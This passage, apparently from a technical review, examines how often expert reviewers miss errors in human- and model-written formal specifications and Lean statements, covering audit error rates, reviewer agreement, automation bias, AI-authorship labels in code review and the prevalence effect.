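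The later checks also covered the 91 specifications that experts had written, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 60 errors were in those. If the experts' specifications failed at the same rate as the rest, about five of the 60 errors would be in them. The first calculation would then give 45 out of 100.

The reviewers probably caught between a third and a half of the errors now known, and a smaller share of all the errors if some are still undiscovered. At least 13.1% of the specifications were wrong before the first expert review. If the other three checks all came later, 87 of the 1,006 specifications, or 8.6%, were still wrong after it. This discouraging result is the most direct evidence so far on how well experts review specifications written by a model.

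Experts could find more errors than this. Seven minutes is not long to review a specification, a program and a proof, when the median specification is 26 lines long. Two experts went back to the 152 postconditions that software couldn't run, considered only whether each was strong enough, and found 13 (8.6%) that were not (third row). Automated tests found that a similar share of the other 854, 7.0%, were too weak, although the two sets differ in difficulty.

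Xie and colleagues don't report how many correct specifications the reviewers wrongly flagged, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Fifty Dafny programs that people wrote

Program specifications written by people also have errors that a later check can find. The DafnySynthesis collection includes 50 small programs that people translated by hand from Python into Dafny and wrote specifications for. Researchers have used these specifications as correct answers when judging models.

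Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, used a tool to compare 33 of the 50 programs with their specifications and English descriptions. The other 17 were not suitable for the tool. It rejected nine of the 33, and closer inspection showed that three of those were correct and six were not. In five of the six, the English description contradicted the precondition, and the sixth had a postcondition that was far too weak. The error rate among the 33 programs was therefore 18%.

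Zeng and colleagues later applied their own test to all 50 programs. They cite the earlier work as finding 10% of the specifications wrong, which would be five programs, although Sun and colleagues list six. They found nine more programs with an ambiguous specification or a bug in the code, which brings their total to 14 out of 50, or 28%.

That total probably overstates the number of wrong specifications. Some of the faults are in the code, and Zeng and colleagues' test can reject a faithful specification that allows more than one output. But they managed to fix only eight of the 14 programs, which suggests that many of the faults were more than careless mistakes.

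The nine new cases could all be among the 17 of 50 programs that were outside the scope of Sun and colleagues' tool. If so, they don't contradict the earlier study's conclusion that every program the tool accepted was correct.

### A baseline for human-written statements

Most of these errors are in statements written by people. The table shows who wrote the statements in each collection and how many known errors remained after experts approved or published the statements.

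| Collection | Who wrote the statements | Known errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnnalsChallenge | People | 11 of 50 | 22% |
| Formal Conjectures, audited set | People, some perhaps with AI tools | 14 of 100 | 14% |
| ProofNet | People | 118 of 371 | 32% |
| miniF2F | People | 185 of 488 | 38% |
| DafnySynthesis | People | 14 of 50 | 28% |
| VeriContest, after the first expert review | Mostly a model | 87 of 1,006 | 9% |

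In the other rows, experts also miss errors in each other's statements, even when they know the subject and review carefully. This weakens the case for blaming the errors missed in VeriContest on the model, perhaps because its specifications look more polished than they are.

The last row also doesn't show that models write better specifications than people do. VeriContest's specifications are for contest problems with clear descriptions, and Verus had already filtered out many bad specifications. The AnnalsChallenge statements come from research papers that sometimes leave out assumptions. The miniF2F figure includes mild simplifications that a more lenient auditor would have accepted. The re-audits also differed in thoroughness, and a more thorough one finds more errors.

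These figures are therefore a baseline. They suggest that an error rate of 10% or more is common in formal statements that people wrote and others rely on. They don't show whether reviewers would have done better or worse with a model's work.

### From one statement to a hundred

Missed errors matter more when more statements have to be right at once. Suppose 10% of a model's statements are wrong, and reviewers discard 60% of the wrong ones, which is better than the VeriContest reviewers did, and none of the correct ones. About 4.3% of the statements they approve would still be wrong.

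In general, if a share e of the statements is wrong and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the wrong share of the approved statements is

e(1 − d) / (1 − ed).

An error rate of 4.3% may be tolerable in a benchmark, where it shifts a score by a few points, but it is a much bigger problem for a safety argument that depends on 100 approved specifications. If errors occur independently, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.957¹⁰⁰, or about 1%.

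| Wrong before review | Errors caught | Wrong after review | Chance that 100 approved statements are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 60% | 4.3% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% | 33% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.4% | 67% |

Real errors aren't independent, because many statements in a project use the same definitions. A mistake like the one about odd coefficients introduces an error into every theorem that mentions them. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes a project more likely to have no errors, but a project that has one is likely to have several.

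The last row of the table shows how much the number of remaining errors depends on how many the writer made. If 1% of statements are wrong at the start, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors leave as few behind as reviewers who catch 96% when 10% are wrong. The newest models may be close to that 1% on textbook mathematics. But reviewers may catch less than the assumed 60% if a better model's mistakes are subtler.

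## Do expert reviewers agree on what counts as an error?

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know which statements are wrong, and they usually rely on labels from other experts. Errors in those labels can make a good reviewer look bad. Suppose 20 of 100 statements are wrong, but the experts labelled only 15 of them as wrong. A reviewer who flags all 20 appears to have raised five false alarms, while one who flags only those 15 gets a perfect score.

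Combining several people's labels can hide their disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers code summaries and descriptions of code changes, reports that pooling the ratings of people who disagree often makes model judges appear to match or surpass people. How much experts agree therefore gives some idea of how far to trust their labels, although experts can agree on a mistake.

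### Why 94% agreement can be weak

Two reviewers can agree on nearly every statement and still disagree about most of the errors. Suppose each flags five statements out of 100, and they have only two of those in common. They agree on 94 of the 100 statements, but on only two of the eight that at least one of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If p is the share of statements on which two reviewers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them flags a statement, then

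κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, each reviewer accepts 95% of statements, so by chance they would both accept 0.95 × 0.95 of them and both flag 0.05 × 0.05. The sum, c, is 0.905, which gives a kappa of 0.37. If each reviewer had flagged half of the statements and they still agreed on 94, c would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.88.

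Kappa falls when nearly all statements belong to one class, because chance agreement is then high. This is useful when errors are rare and we want to know whether reviewers find the same ones. But it also means that kappas from samples with different error rates aren't directly comparable.

### Three reviewers and two samples

Zhang and colleagues had three reviewers score Lean translations of textbook statements from 0 to 10, and counted a score of 9 or 10 as faithful. The reviewers had graduate training in mathematics or computer science, and two of them were co-authors of the paper.

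One sample consisted of 59 translations that Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic, produced from randomly chosen statements. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 75.9% to 91.1% of them. Six didn't compile and counted as unfaithful regardless of the reviewers' judgment, which probably raised agreement slightly.

Reviewers agreed less on 69 compiling translations that GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, had rejected. The GPT-5.2 agent had written nearly all of these. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 69.6% to 74.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.12 to 0.27. Of the translations on which two reviewers agreed, the third disagreed on 16% to 23%.

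The kappas are so low partly because most of these translations were wrong. Of the agent's 67 rejected translations, one reviewer accepted 22 and another accepted 18. If they had accepted translations at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 58%, so agreement of 70% would give a kappa of only 0.29. But the raw agreement was also lower than on the random sample, probably because the judge had already removed most of the straightforward translations that everyone would accept.

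The reviewers didn't simply differ in how strict they were:

| Reviewer | Accepted in the random sample | Accepted among the agent's rejected translations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 2 | 36 of 58 (62%) | 22 of 67 (33%) |
| Reviewer 3 | 51 of 59 (86%) | 18 of 67 (27%) |
| Reviewer 4 | 46 of 56 (82%) | 8 of 62 (13%) |

Reviewer 2 accepted the smallest share of the random sample but the largest share of the rejected translations, so adjusting each reviewer's threshold for acceptance would not have made them agree. They must have noticed different problems or weighed them differently.

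The acceptance rate also depends on the voting rule. Of the 46 Aristotle translations that the model judges had accepted, a majority of the reviewers accepted 44 (96%). All three reviewers scored only 44 of the 46, and all three accepted 32 of the translations they had all scored (73%).

### Three wrong statements that most reviewers accepted

Zhang and colleagues used Lean to show that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. All three are easy to misread, and an earlier section described two of them.

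- **The sum of a series.** This is the translation that assumes too much by using `HasSum`. The reviewers gave it 5, 10 and 10.
- **A missing order between a and b.** The translation leaves out the hypothesis a ≤ b and is false when b is smaller than a. A simple integral shows how the order can matter. The integral of 0 from a to b is at most the integral of 1, which is b − a, but only if a ≤ b. With a = 1 and b = 0, the claim would be 0 ≤ −1. Anyone used to writing "the interval from a to b" takes the order for granted.
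- **The wrong operation modulo 2p.** This is the translation that compares a group with the integers modulo 2p under multiplication instead of addition. No group can match those, so the statement is false for the cyclic groups it is meant to describe.

These are missed errors, because a reviewer who learned the relevant fact would presumably change the score. The last two are among the 13 translations by the GPT-5.2 agent that the human majority had judged faithful, so at least 56 of the agent's 67 rejected translations are real errors, not 54.

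A majority vote helps most when reviewers miss different things. If each of three reviewers had a 20% chance of missing an error, independently of the others, a majority would miss it about 10% of the time. But if all three are unaware that `HasSum` requires absolute convergence, a vote doesn't help. For the series, one reviewer correctly gave a low score, but the other two outvoted that reviewer.

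### When reviewers can know the same facts and still disagree

Some disagreements would remain even if every reviewer knew Lean perfectly. One exercise in the random sample asks for a proof that the map φ(x) = (x, 1), from a group G to the pairs G × H, is an injective homomorphism. Injective means that different elements go to different pairs, and a homomorphism is a map that preserves multiplication. The Lean translation is

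```
theorem inl_injective (G H : Type*) [Group G] [Group H] :
    Function.Injective (MonoidHom.inl G H)
```

`MonoidHom.inl G H` is Mathlib's name for this map. Its type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism, so the only claim in the conclusion is that it is injective. The reviewers scored the translation 7, 10 and 6, so the majority rejected it.

The reviewers differed over whether a property that comes with the type counts as part of the statement. They could disagree about this even if none of them had overlooked anything. Lean guarantees both properties, so nothing is missing for someone who wants to know that the theorem is true. But if the theorem is set as an exercise, half of the work is already done, because Mathlib has proved that the map preserves multiplication. A reviewer can't decide whether the translation leaves something out without knowing what it is for.

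The source statements can also be defective. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 textbook statements. Nine are false as written, seven lost context when the researchers extracted them, and two use the term "matrix group" without defining it. The term can mean any group of invertible matrices under multiplication, or only such a group that contains every invertible matrix that is a limit of its members. Two translators could reasonably choose different meanings.

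One of the false statements concerns two continuous functions from a space X to a space Y that agree on a dense subset of X, meaning one that comes arbitrarily close to every point of X. The textbook says the functions are equal if X is Hausdorff, which means that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, but the condition should be on Y. A translator can copy the mistake or correct it, and a reviewer can reasonably call either version unfaithful. Browning and colleagues faced the same choice when they found seven published theorems that were false as written.

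Other false statements fail only in a case the author would have thought too trivial to mention. Two are about the compactness of a product of spaces X × Y. Both are false when one space is empty and the other isn't compact, because the product is then empty and therefore compact. When the newer models translated these statements, Claude Opus 5.5 added the condition that the spaces are non-empty, while GPT-6 Astra translated them as written.

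If a source statement is false or has two meanings, a more careful audit won't produce a correct label until someone decides whether translators should copy or repair false statements, and which meaning of an ambiguous one to use. However, defective sources explain little of the GPT-5.2 agent's record. People confirmed errors in 53 of the 64 translations it rejected (83%), and in 45 of 55 (82%) after the researchers removed the flagged statements.

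Defects in the source statements matter more when the translator is good. Models that reviewed the 54 rejected translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 found real errors in four and attributed 18 of the rejections at least partly to defective statements. As models improve, a growing share of disputes may be about what the source means.

### Agreement on research papers and on early translations

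Some published agreement figures look higher but concern easier questions. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 143 results from recent papers in theoretical computer science. Five experts with PhD-level training prepared it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts agreed on 86% of the short summaries of each paper's main claim, 90% of the theorems in ordinary language and 93% of the formal proofs.

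None of these figures measures agreement on whether a formal statement is faithful. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, which leaves reviewers less to disagree about. The paper has no agreement figure for the formal statements, but they needed the most correction. The experts substantively changed 31% of the model's draft formal statements, compared with 15% of its draft formal proofs.

In *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), experts judged whether 60 translations from ordinary language into Lean, all of which compiled, were successful. Their agreement was 0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. That is well above the 0.12 to 0.27 on the translations GPT-5.2 rejected, but it doesn't show that reviewers were better in 2024. The average score was 0.62, so the sample was much more evenly divided between good and bad translations,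 which tends to raise kappa. Models were also much weaker then, and their mistakes may have been easier to see.

### What a split vote is good for

Xie and colleagues give the best evidence that disagreement between reviewers can reveal errors. Two experts checked VeriContest's 1,006 preconditions and agreed on 993 (98.7%). All 13 disputed preconditions turned out to be wrong. The review found 14 wrong preconditions in total, so only one had been flagged by both experts.

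The 98.7% agreement rate is misleading because nearly all the preconditions were acceptable, so two reviewers who each flagged a few at random would have agreed almost as often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.13, no matter which reviewer flagged each of the 13 disputed cases.

The two reviewers initially agreed on 131 (86.2%) of the 152 postconditions that software couldn't run. They discussed the other 21 and concluded that 10 were too weak and 11 were acceptable.

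| | Preconditions | Postconditions software couldn't run |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,006 | 152 |
| Disputed | 13 | 21 |
| Disputed and wrong | 13 | 10 |
| Flagged by both reviewers and wrong | 1 | 3 |

The two reviews, followed by discussion of the disputed cases, found 27 errors. If Xie and colleagues had corrected a specification only when both reviewers flagged it, they would have found four. One reviewer flagged each of the other 23 and the other missed it, so a reviewer working alone would have found 57% of the errors on average. The discussion took little work because there were only 34 disputes in 1,158 reviews.

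The 11 acceptable postconditions also give a rare indication of false alarms, since in each case one reviewer had presumably flagged a postcondition that both later accepted. These false alarms are a small drawback compared with the benefit of finding ten errors, though the reviewers who disagreed also decided which of them had been right.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can suggest how many errors both missed. Suppose the ten disputed errors in postconditions were divided evenly, so that each reviewer found eight, including the three they both found. Each then caught three of the other's eight, or 37.5%. If each reviewer caught that share of all the errors, there were about 21 in total, and both reviewers missed about eight. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The numbers here are too small for a reliable estimate, and an uneven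 division would lower the estimate. If some errors were easy for both reviewers to find and others were hard for both, the true number would be higher than estimated.

In other fields too, disagreement between reviewers is a sign that a case is borderline. In *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), three people rated models' attempts to make compiled programs readable. Their scores differed by two points or more on 253 of 1,233 outputs, mainly those of medium quality. They generally agreed on outputs that were clearly good or clearly poor.

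A split vote on a formal statement is a good reason to review it again, and a team that records only the majority's verdict loses track of which statements were disputed. The reviewers should first identify what they disagree about. If they disagree about what the statement means in Lean, someone can test a case or look up a definition. If they disagree about what the source means, they need to ask its author or write down the interpretation they chose. Errors can also remain after a unanimous vote to accept, and re-audits have found errors in many statements that careful experts had approved.

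## Does AI authorship make human review less reliable?

No known experiment has had people review formal statements with planted errors while varying whether the actual or believed author was a person or an AI system. The closest evidence, mostly from code review, suggests that an AI label has little effect on how many errors reviewers accept and sometimes makes them spend longer on the review. Complicated text, a large volume of output and a low error rate are probably more serious problems, and they would affect even reviewers who didn't know who the author was.

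Two studies come close to testing whether AI authorship makes human review less reliable. People in both judged specifications that models had written, but neither study varied what they believed about who wrote them. In the user study in *SpecSyn* (2026), which describes a tool for writing program specifications, 17 graduate students rated 70 pairs of code and specification without knowing which method had produced each one. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten students rated descriptions of software behaviour that language models had derived from food-safety regulations. All ten knew that models had written the descriptions, which the paper lists as a possible distortion of its results. Both studies collected ratings of quality, and a high rating doesn't show that the reader would have noticed an error.

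### Four ways authorship could matter

The most common worry is that reviewers may check a statement less carefully if they believe a capable model wrote it than if they believe a student did.

The text itself can also mislead reviewers. A model may write a wrong formula with sensible names, a tidy layout and a comment that accurately describes the intended meaning. Its draft may lack the slips, such as a misspelt name or a clumsy line, that often appear in a person's draft and make a reader slow down.

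Models can often both write a formal statement and prove it. A reviewer may then take the proof as evidence that the statement says what was intended, although a statement that is too weak is usually easier to prove. Because models produce statements faster than people can read them, reviewers may also spend less time on each one.

Of these problems, only trust in the label depends on what the reviewer believes about the author. Hiding the author's name would remove that problem but not the others, so experiments that vary only the label can't show how serious the others are.

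### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong output from an automated system (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning of it (an error of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of error with non-AI automation in aviation and monitoring tasks. It also cites evidence of automation bias among people who use AI to help with decisions, including medical diagnoses.

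Reviewers can make errors of commission, such as approving a wrong Lean statement because a model wrote it, and errors of omission, such as not trying the value zero because an automatic checker raised no warning about it. Work on language models concentrates on errors of commission, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that researchers often describe overreliance in those terms. Errors of omission may matter just as much for formal specifications, because a compiler, and often a verifier, has usually passed a specification before a reviewer sees it.

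### What 2,784 people missed

The randomized experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite is much larger than any of the studies of code review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. But the researchers had chosen every figure by hand to control the errors. Each person checked ten figures, of which only the last seven counted, and four of those seven were wrong.

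| Kind of error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| A typing error, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts as an answer | 31% |

People missed most of the errors in the last row even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. These errors resemble the hardest ones in Lean, where a statement looks right unless the reader knows exactly what a definition requires. An expert in Lean knows far more of the relevant definitions than an online worker knows about emissions accounting, so the 31% figure doesn't predict how expert reviewers would do. But the ranking may well carry over. Compilers already catch many typing errors, so a larger share of the errors left for reviewers are hard to see.

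Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of extra effort. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this group marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half. Bengio and colleagues cite this result as evidence that people rely on mental shortcuts. The effect in the original paper is more mixed, because the extra work reduced false alarms as well as detection. In a simple comparison, overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and a regression found no difference.

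The extra work therefore made people more willing to accept what they saw, without making their answers worse on average. This willingness is still a concern for formal specifications, because a missed error can do much more harm than a false alarm. Rejecting a specification also tends to take more work than approving it, since the reviewer has to explain or fix the problem.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and raised more false alarms, and they were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have been more careful people in general.

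Every figure in the experiment carried the AI label. Without a comparison group who believed that a person had supplied the figures, the experiment can't show that the label caused anyone to miss an error. Just as many people might have accepted the figures that broke the rules if those figures had carried a colleague's name.

### Do experts on familiar tasks show the same bias?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of people who used AI to help them analyse data. Nine studies had found automation bias and four had not. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that online workers' incentives explain much of the evidence for automation bias, because these workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer.

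Five of the studies that found bias used online workers for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with expert knowledge on work unlike their own, for instance by having medical students label articles. The remaining three gave experts a task from their actual work and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. The subgroups of studies that found bias add up to ten instead of nine, so the exact counts are unreliable, but bias was clearly weaker or absent when experts did realistic tasks.

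This is encouraging for formal review, where the reviewers are usually specialists who care about the result, but the comparison has weaknesses. The studies differed in difficulty as well as in who took part, and most of those that found bias involved predictions, which are harder than judgements about the present. The experts could also often reach their own decision from the raw data, such as a patient's records. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view. A reviewer of a formal statement nearly always sees the model's version first, and can compare it only with the source.

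Reviewers can miss many errors even if their bias is weak. The experts who reviewed VeriContest did a realistic task in their own field and missed more than half of the known errors.

### What an AI label does to code reviewers

The closest existing experiment is about code. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues had 385 participants review a set of code changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label named a person or an AI as the author. This let them measure how often people accepted an incorrect revision, which is the outcome that matters most here.

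The authorship label had no statistically supported effect, but code complexity did. People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex, though there was no statistical evidence that complexity made the label matter more.

A result like this can rule out a large effect of the label more easily than a small one. If the four combinations of label and correctness were equally common, about 96 people saw a wrong revision with each label. An experiment with groups of that size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points in the detection rate. A drop that large would be serious in a project with thousands of specifications.

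Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, used a larger sample of professionals but didn't measure missed errors. They had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review the same four pieces of code. A randomly assigned message beside each piece stated whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

The AI label made no detectable difference to any outcome, including ratings of the code and the number of reviewers' comments. Its estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.034 on a standardized scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.061. The seniority label did matter, with engineers rating identical code lower on quality, readability and security when they thought a junior colleague had written it.

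Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues did not include the number of bugs the engineers found among their outcomes. They also did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI label. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 written responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about the other code. If many others missed the label, the experiment would understate the label's effect.

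The tasks in both experiments resemble reading Verus, where the reader also has to work out what a formal text allows. The results apply less well to Lean, where a reader usually can't imagine running a statement on an example. Familiarity with AI may also matter. Nearly 98% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code, and they may have learned which mistakes to expect. Fewer people can have that kind of experience with machine-written specifications.

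If reviewers go easier on a senior colleague's code, as the seniority result suggests, they may also go easier on a formal statement by a well-known mathematician. They could then review a statement labeled as AI-written more carefully than one with the mathematician's name on it.

### When reviewers distrust AI

Several studies suggest that people are harder on AI output than on human work. Butler and colleagues describe an experiment at a large Chinese technology company in which code reviewers rated engineers as 9% less competent when the engineers had used AI. The whole effect came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. An older brain-imaging study of 37 students found that they accepted code changes less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that the difference was small and that the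 supposed author was an automated repair tool that predated modern language models.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. About 65% reported less initial trust in those written by AI, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. Other answers point the same way:

| Answer | For human authors | For AI authors |
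|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through critical cases is sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| I block approval if doubts remain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Unclear ownership is a reason to pause the review | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The first row is the most relevant to formal specifications because working through critical cases, such as an empty list or a zero, is how readers find many of the errors that a compiler accepts. But these are reports of what people believe they do.

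For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking study, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners four short Python files to review. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label attributing them to an AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

Participants looked at the code for longer when it had the label. On one 25-line passage, they spent an extra 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. The difference was small on very short passages. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't support this. Eyes make shorter jumps when people read line by line, and participants' jumps were about the same length with and without the label.

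Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure who found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. Distrust may not explain all of the extra time. The AI label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and some participants kept looking back and forth between the prompt and the code. Reviewers of a formal statement have a source to compare it with whether a person or a model wrote it, so an AI label might add less reading time.

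The interviews also suggest that opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. One game developer said he would assume a person had a reason for writing oddly complex code, but would be suspicious of the same code from an AI. A test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right, and paid little attention to the labelled passages. In a team with equal numbers of each, the label would appear to have no effect, even though half the team would be checking the logic less.

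In a smaller experiment, however, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 28 developers check and fix code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told half of them where the code came from (*Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*). According to Rahman and colleagues, telling them increased some kinds of checking and improved performance. With 14 people in each group, this result is suggestive at most.

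Distrust was also associated with better work in a study of students writing formal specifications. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 undergraduates learning the B-method, a way of specifying a system's possible states and the operations that change them. The students wrote one specification without AI, then another for a similarly difficult task with ChatGPT available. Their teachers graded both.

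| Year | Students | Average mark without ChatGPT | Average mark with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 77.9% | 59.8% |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.3% | 70.9% |

Students who gave ChatGPT little credit for their work tended to get higher marks. They may have checked its answers more carefully, or they may just have been stronger students who needed less help.

The fall in marks is weak evidence that ChatGPT did harm. No group did the second task without it, so marks may have fallen because the task was harder. The first task counted for 30% of the course mark, which gave students a strong reason to do it well. For the second, they were also asked to reuse as much of ChatGPT's output as they could, while putting correctness first. The students were beginners, the models are now very old, and writing a specification with help is different from reviewing a finished one. Readers can learn little from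 the study about experts in Lean or Verus, except that access to a model doesn't make up for not knowing the language.

Human authorship is no guarantee of easier review either, since re-audits found errors in 14% to 38% of the statements in mostly human-written collections.

### Fluent and complicated text

The label experiments on code kept the text the same, so they cannot measure any effect of how models write. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that fluent, confident output leads people to mistake polish for reliability, but their position paper is about language models in general, and most of its examples involve prose. Formal statements must follow the compiler's grammar, so one written by a person and one written by a model may look much more alike than their essays would.

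Names and comments in a formal specification can still vary, and they can affect programmers at every level of expertise. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers tried to solve a problem and then received an AI-written solution with or without comments. The comments significantly influenced how much of the solution they adopted, regardless of their expertise. The experiment was about using code rather than catching errors in it, but it suggests that expertise alone doesn't stop presentation from influencing people.

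Comments may be riskier in formal specifications than in ordinary code. Suppose a model writes "the result contains exactly the elements that both arrays share" above a Dafny postcondition that only forbids other elements, so that an empty result would satisfy it. The comment correctly describes the task, and a reviewer who reads it first may assume the formula means the same thing. Human authors write such comments too, so the size of the problem depends on how often models add them and how closely the formulas match them.

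The evidence on complexity is stronger, because Singh and colleagues varied complexity and measured wrong acceptances. If models write more complicated specifications than people do, reviewers will probably miss more errors in them, regardless of who is labelled as the author. Models sometimes write simple specifications, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rule for counting points in circles. Nobody has measured how often models write complicated ones, or whether experts in Verus write simpler ones for the same tasks.

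### When a proof makes a statement look right

No known experiment tests whether people check a statement less carefully after learning that it has a proof. Such an experiment would be easy to run by showing reviewers the same wrong statement with and without a note that the checker has accepted a proof of it.

*(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI systems that write, run and update software tests. The paper is conceptual, with no participants or measurements. It lists twelve ways engineers might rely too much on such systems, such as accepting a system's account of what a test demonstrates, or treating a log as sufficient evidence without asking whether it is relevant. In one scenario, a test agent reports no failures, but its tests have covered only some of the cases that matter. A proof of a weak specification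 could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

A reviewer is right to give a proof some weight, because it rules out one kind of error, a false theorem statement. Suppose that 80 of 100 statements are faithful, ten are false, and ten are true but too weak. If a prover can prove every true statement, discarding the unproved ones removes the ten false statements. Ten of the remaining 90 are still too weak, so the error rate falls from 20% to 11%.

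Real provers find some true statements too hard, which raises the error rate among the statements they prove. If the prover succeeds on all ten weak statements but only half of the 80 faithful ones, ten of the 50 proved statements are wrong. That error rate is 20%, the same as before the proofs, so the proofs provide no reassurance. If it succeeds on only two of the faithful ones, ten of the 12 proved statements are wrong. A proof of a famous open problem is therefore often a reason to reread the statement, as the maintainers of Formal Conjectures have learned from experience.

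In each case, the remaining errors are also harder to find, because the theorem is true and a search for counterexamples can't reveal them. Careful reading is therefore most necessary once the reviewer has seen a proof and might relax.

### More statements and less time

Even unbiased reviewers can miss more errors when they have more to review. The experts who reviewed VeriContest spent about seven minutes on each problem, or roughly 107 hours on the 915 that the coding agent had prepared. If the agent had prepared ten times as many and the experts had spent the same total time, each problem would have received about 42 seconds.

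On code-sharing sites, many pull requests by AI agents get no human attention, according to Rahman and colleagues. They cite *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), which compared human review of AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects. When people did take part, they often guided the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. Even if a project's members are sceptical of AI, they can't catch errors in changes that none of them read.

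The benefit of extra time is less certain. In the emissions experiment, people who spent longer on the task caught more errors, after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, attitudes and other differences. They also raised more false alarms, and the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Participants chose their own pace, so a slow worker may have been careful or confused. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people stay closer to an AI's first suggestion when they have little time to decide.

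For experts, the effect of extra review time probably depends on the error. A few more minutes may be enough to notice a missing equality case or try an empty list, but not to correct a mistaken belief about a definition such as `HasSum`.

### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

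Specialists show the effect too. In 2013 Karla Evans, Wolfe and a colleague added mammograms with known results to the regular workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms. When radiologists from the same group read those cases in a set where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. One likely reason is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

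The effect doesn't depend on who wrote a statement, but better models could cause it by making errors rare. About three in ten of the GPT-5.2 agent's 198 compiling translations contain an error, while only one error is known in GPT-6 Astra's 214 compiling translations of the same textbooks. Someone reviewing Astra's translations could read for days without finding an error, and might reasonably stop expecting one.

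A few good results may not be enough to make people less careful. Beck and colleagues showed half of their participants three correct figures at the start and the other half three wrong ones, and this made no difference to how they handled the next seven. But Bengio and colleagues cite research in which early experience with a system strongly affected later behaviour. Three figures are also too few to show how people would behave after several hundred.

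Nobody appears to have measured the prevalence effect in reviewers of formal statements, and it could be smaller for them than for luggage screeners. Screeners glance at each image for a few seconds, while reviewers have a specific text to compare with its source. A checklist could also keep reviewers equally thorough whether or not they find errors.

Even an effect as large as the one in the luggage experiment would not cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose half of one model's statements are wrong and reviewers miss 7% of the errors, while 1% of another model's statements are wrong and reviewers miss 30% of the errors. If reviewers reject no correct statements, about 6.5% of the statements they approve from the first model would be wrong, compared with 0.3% from the second.

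## What happened when mathematicians checked the statements behind large AI proofs?

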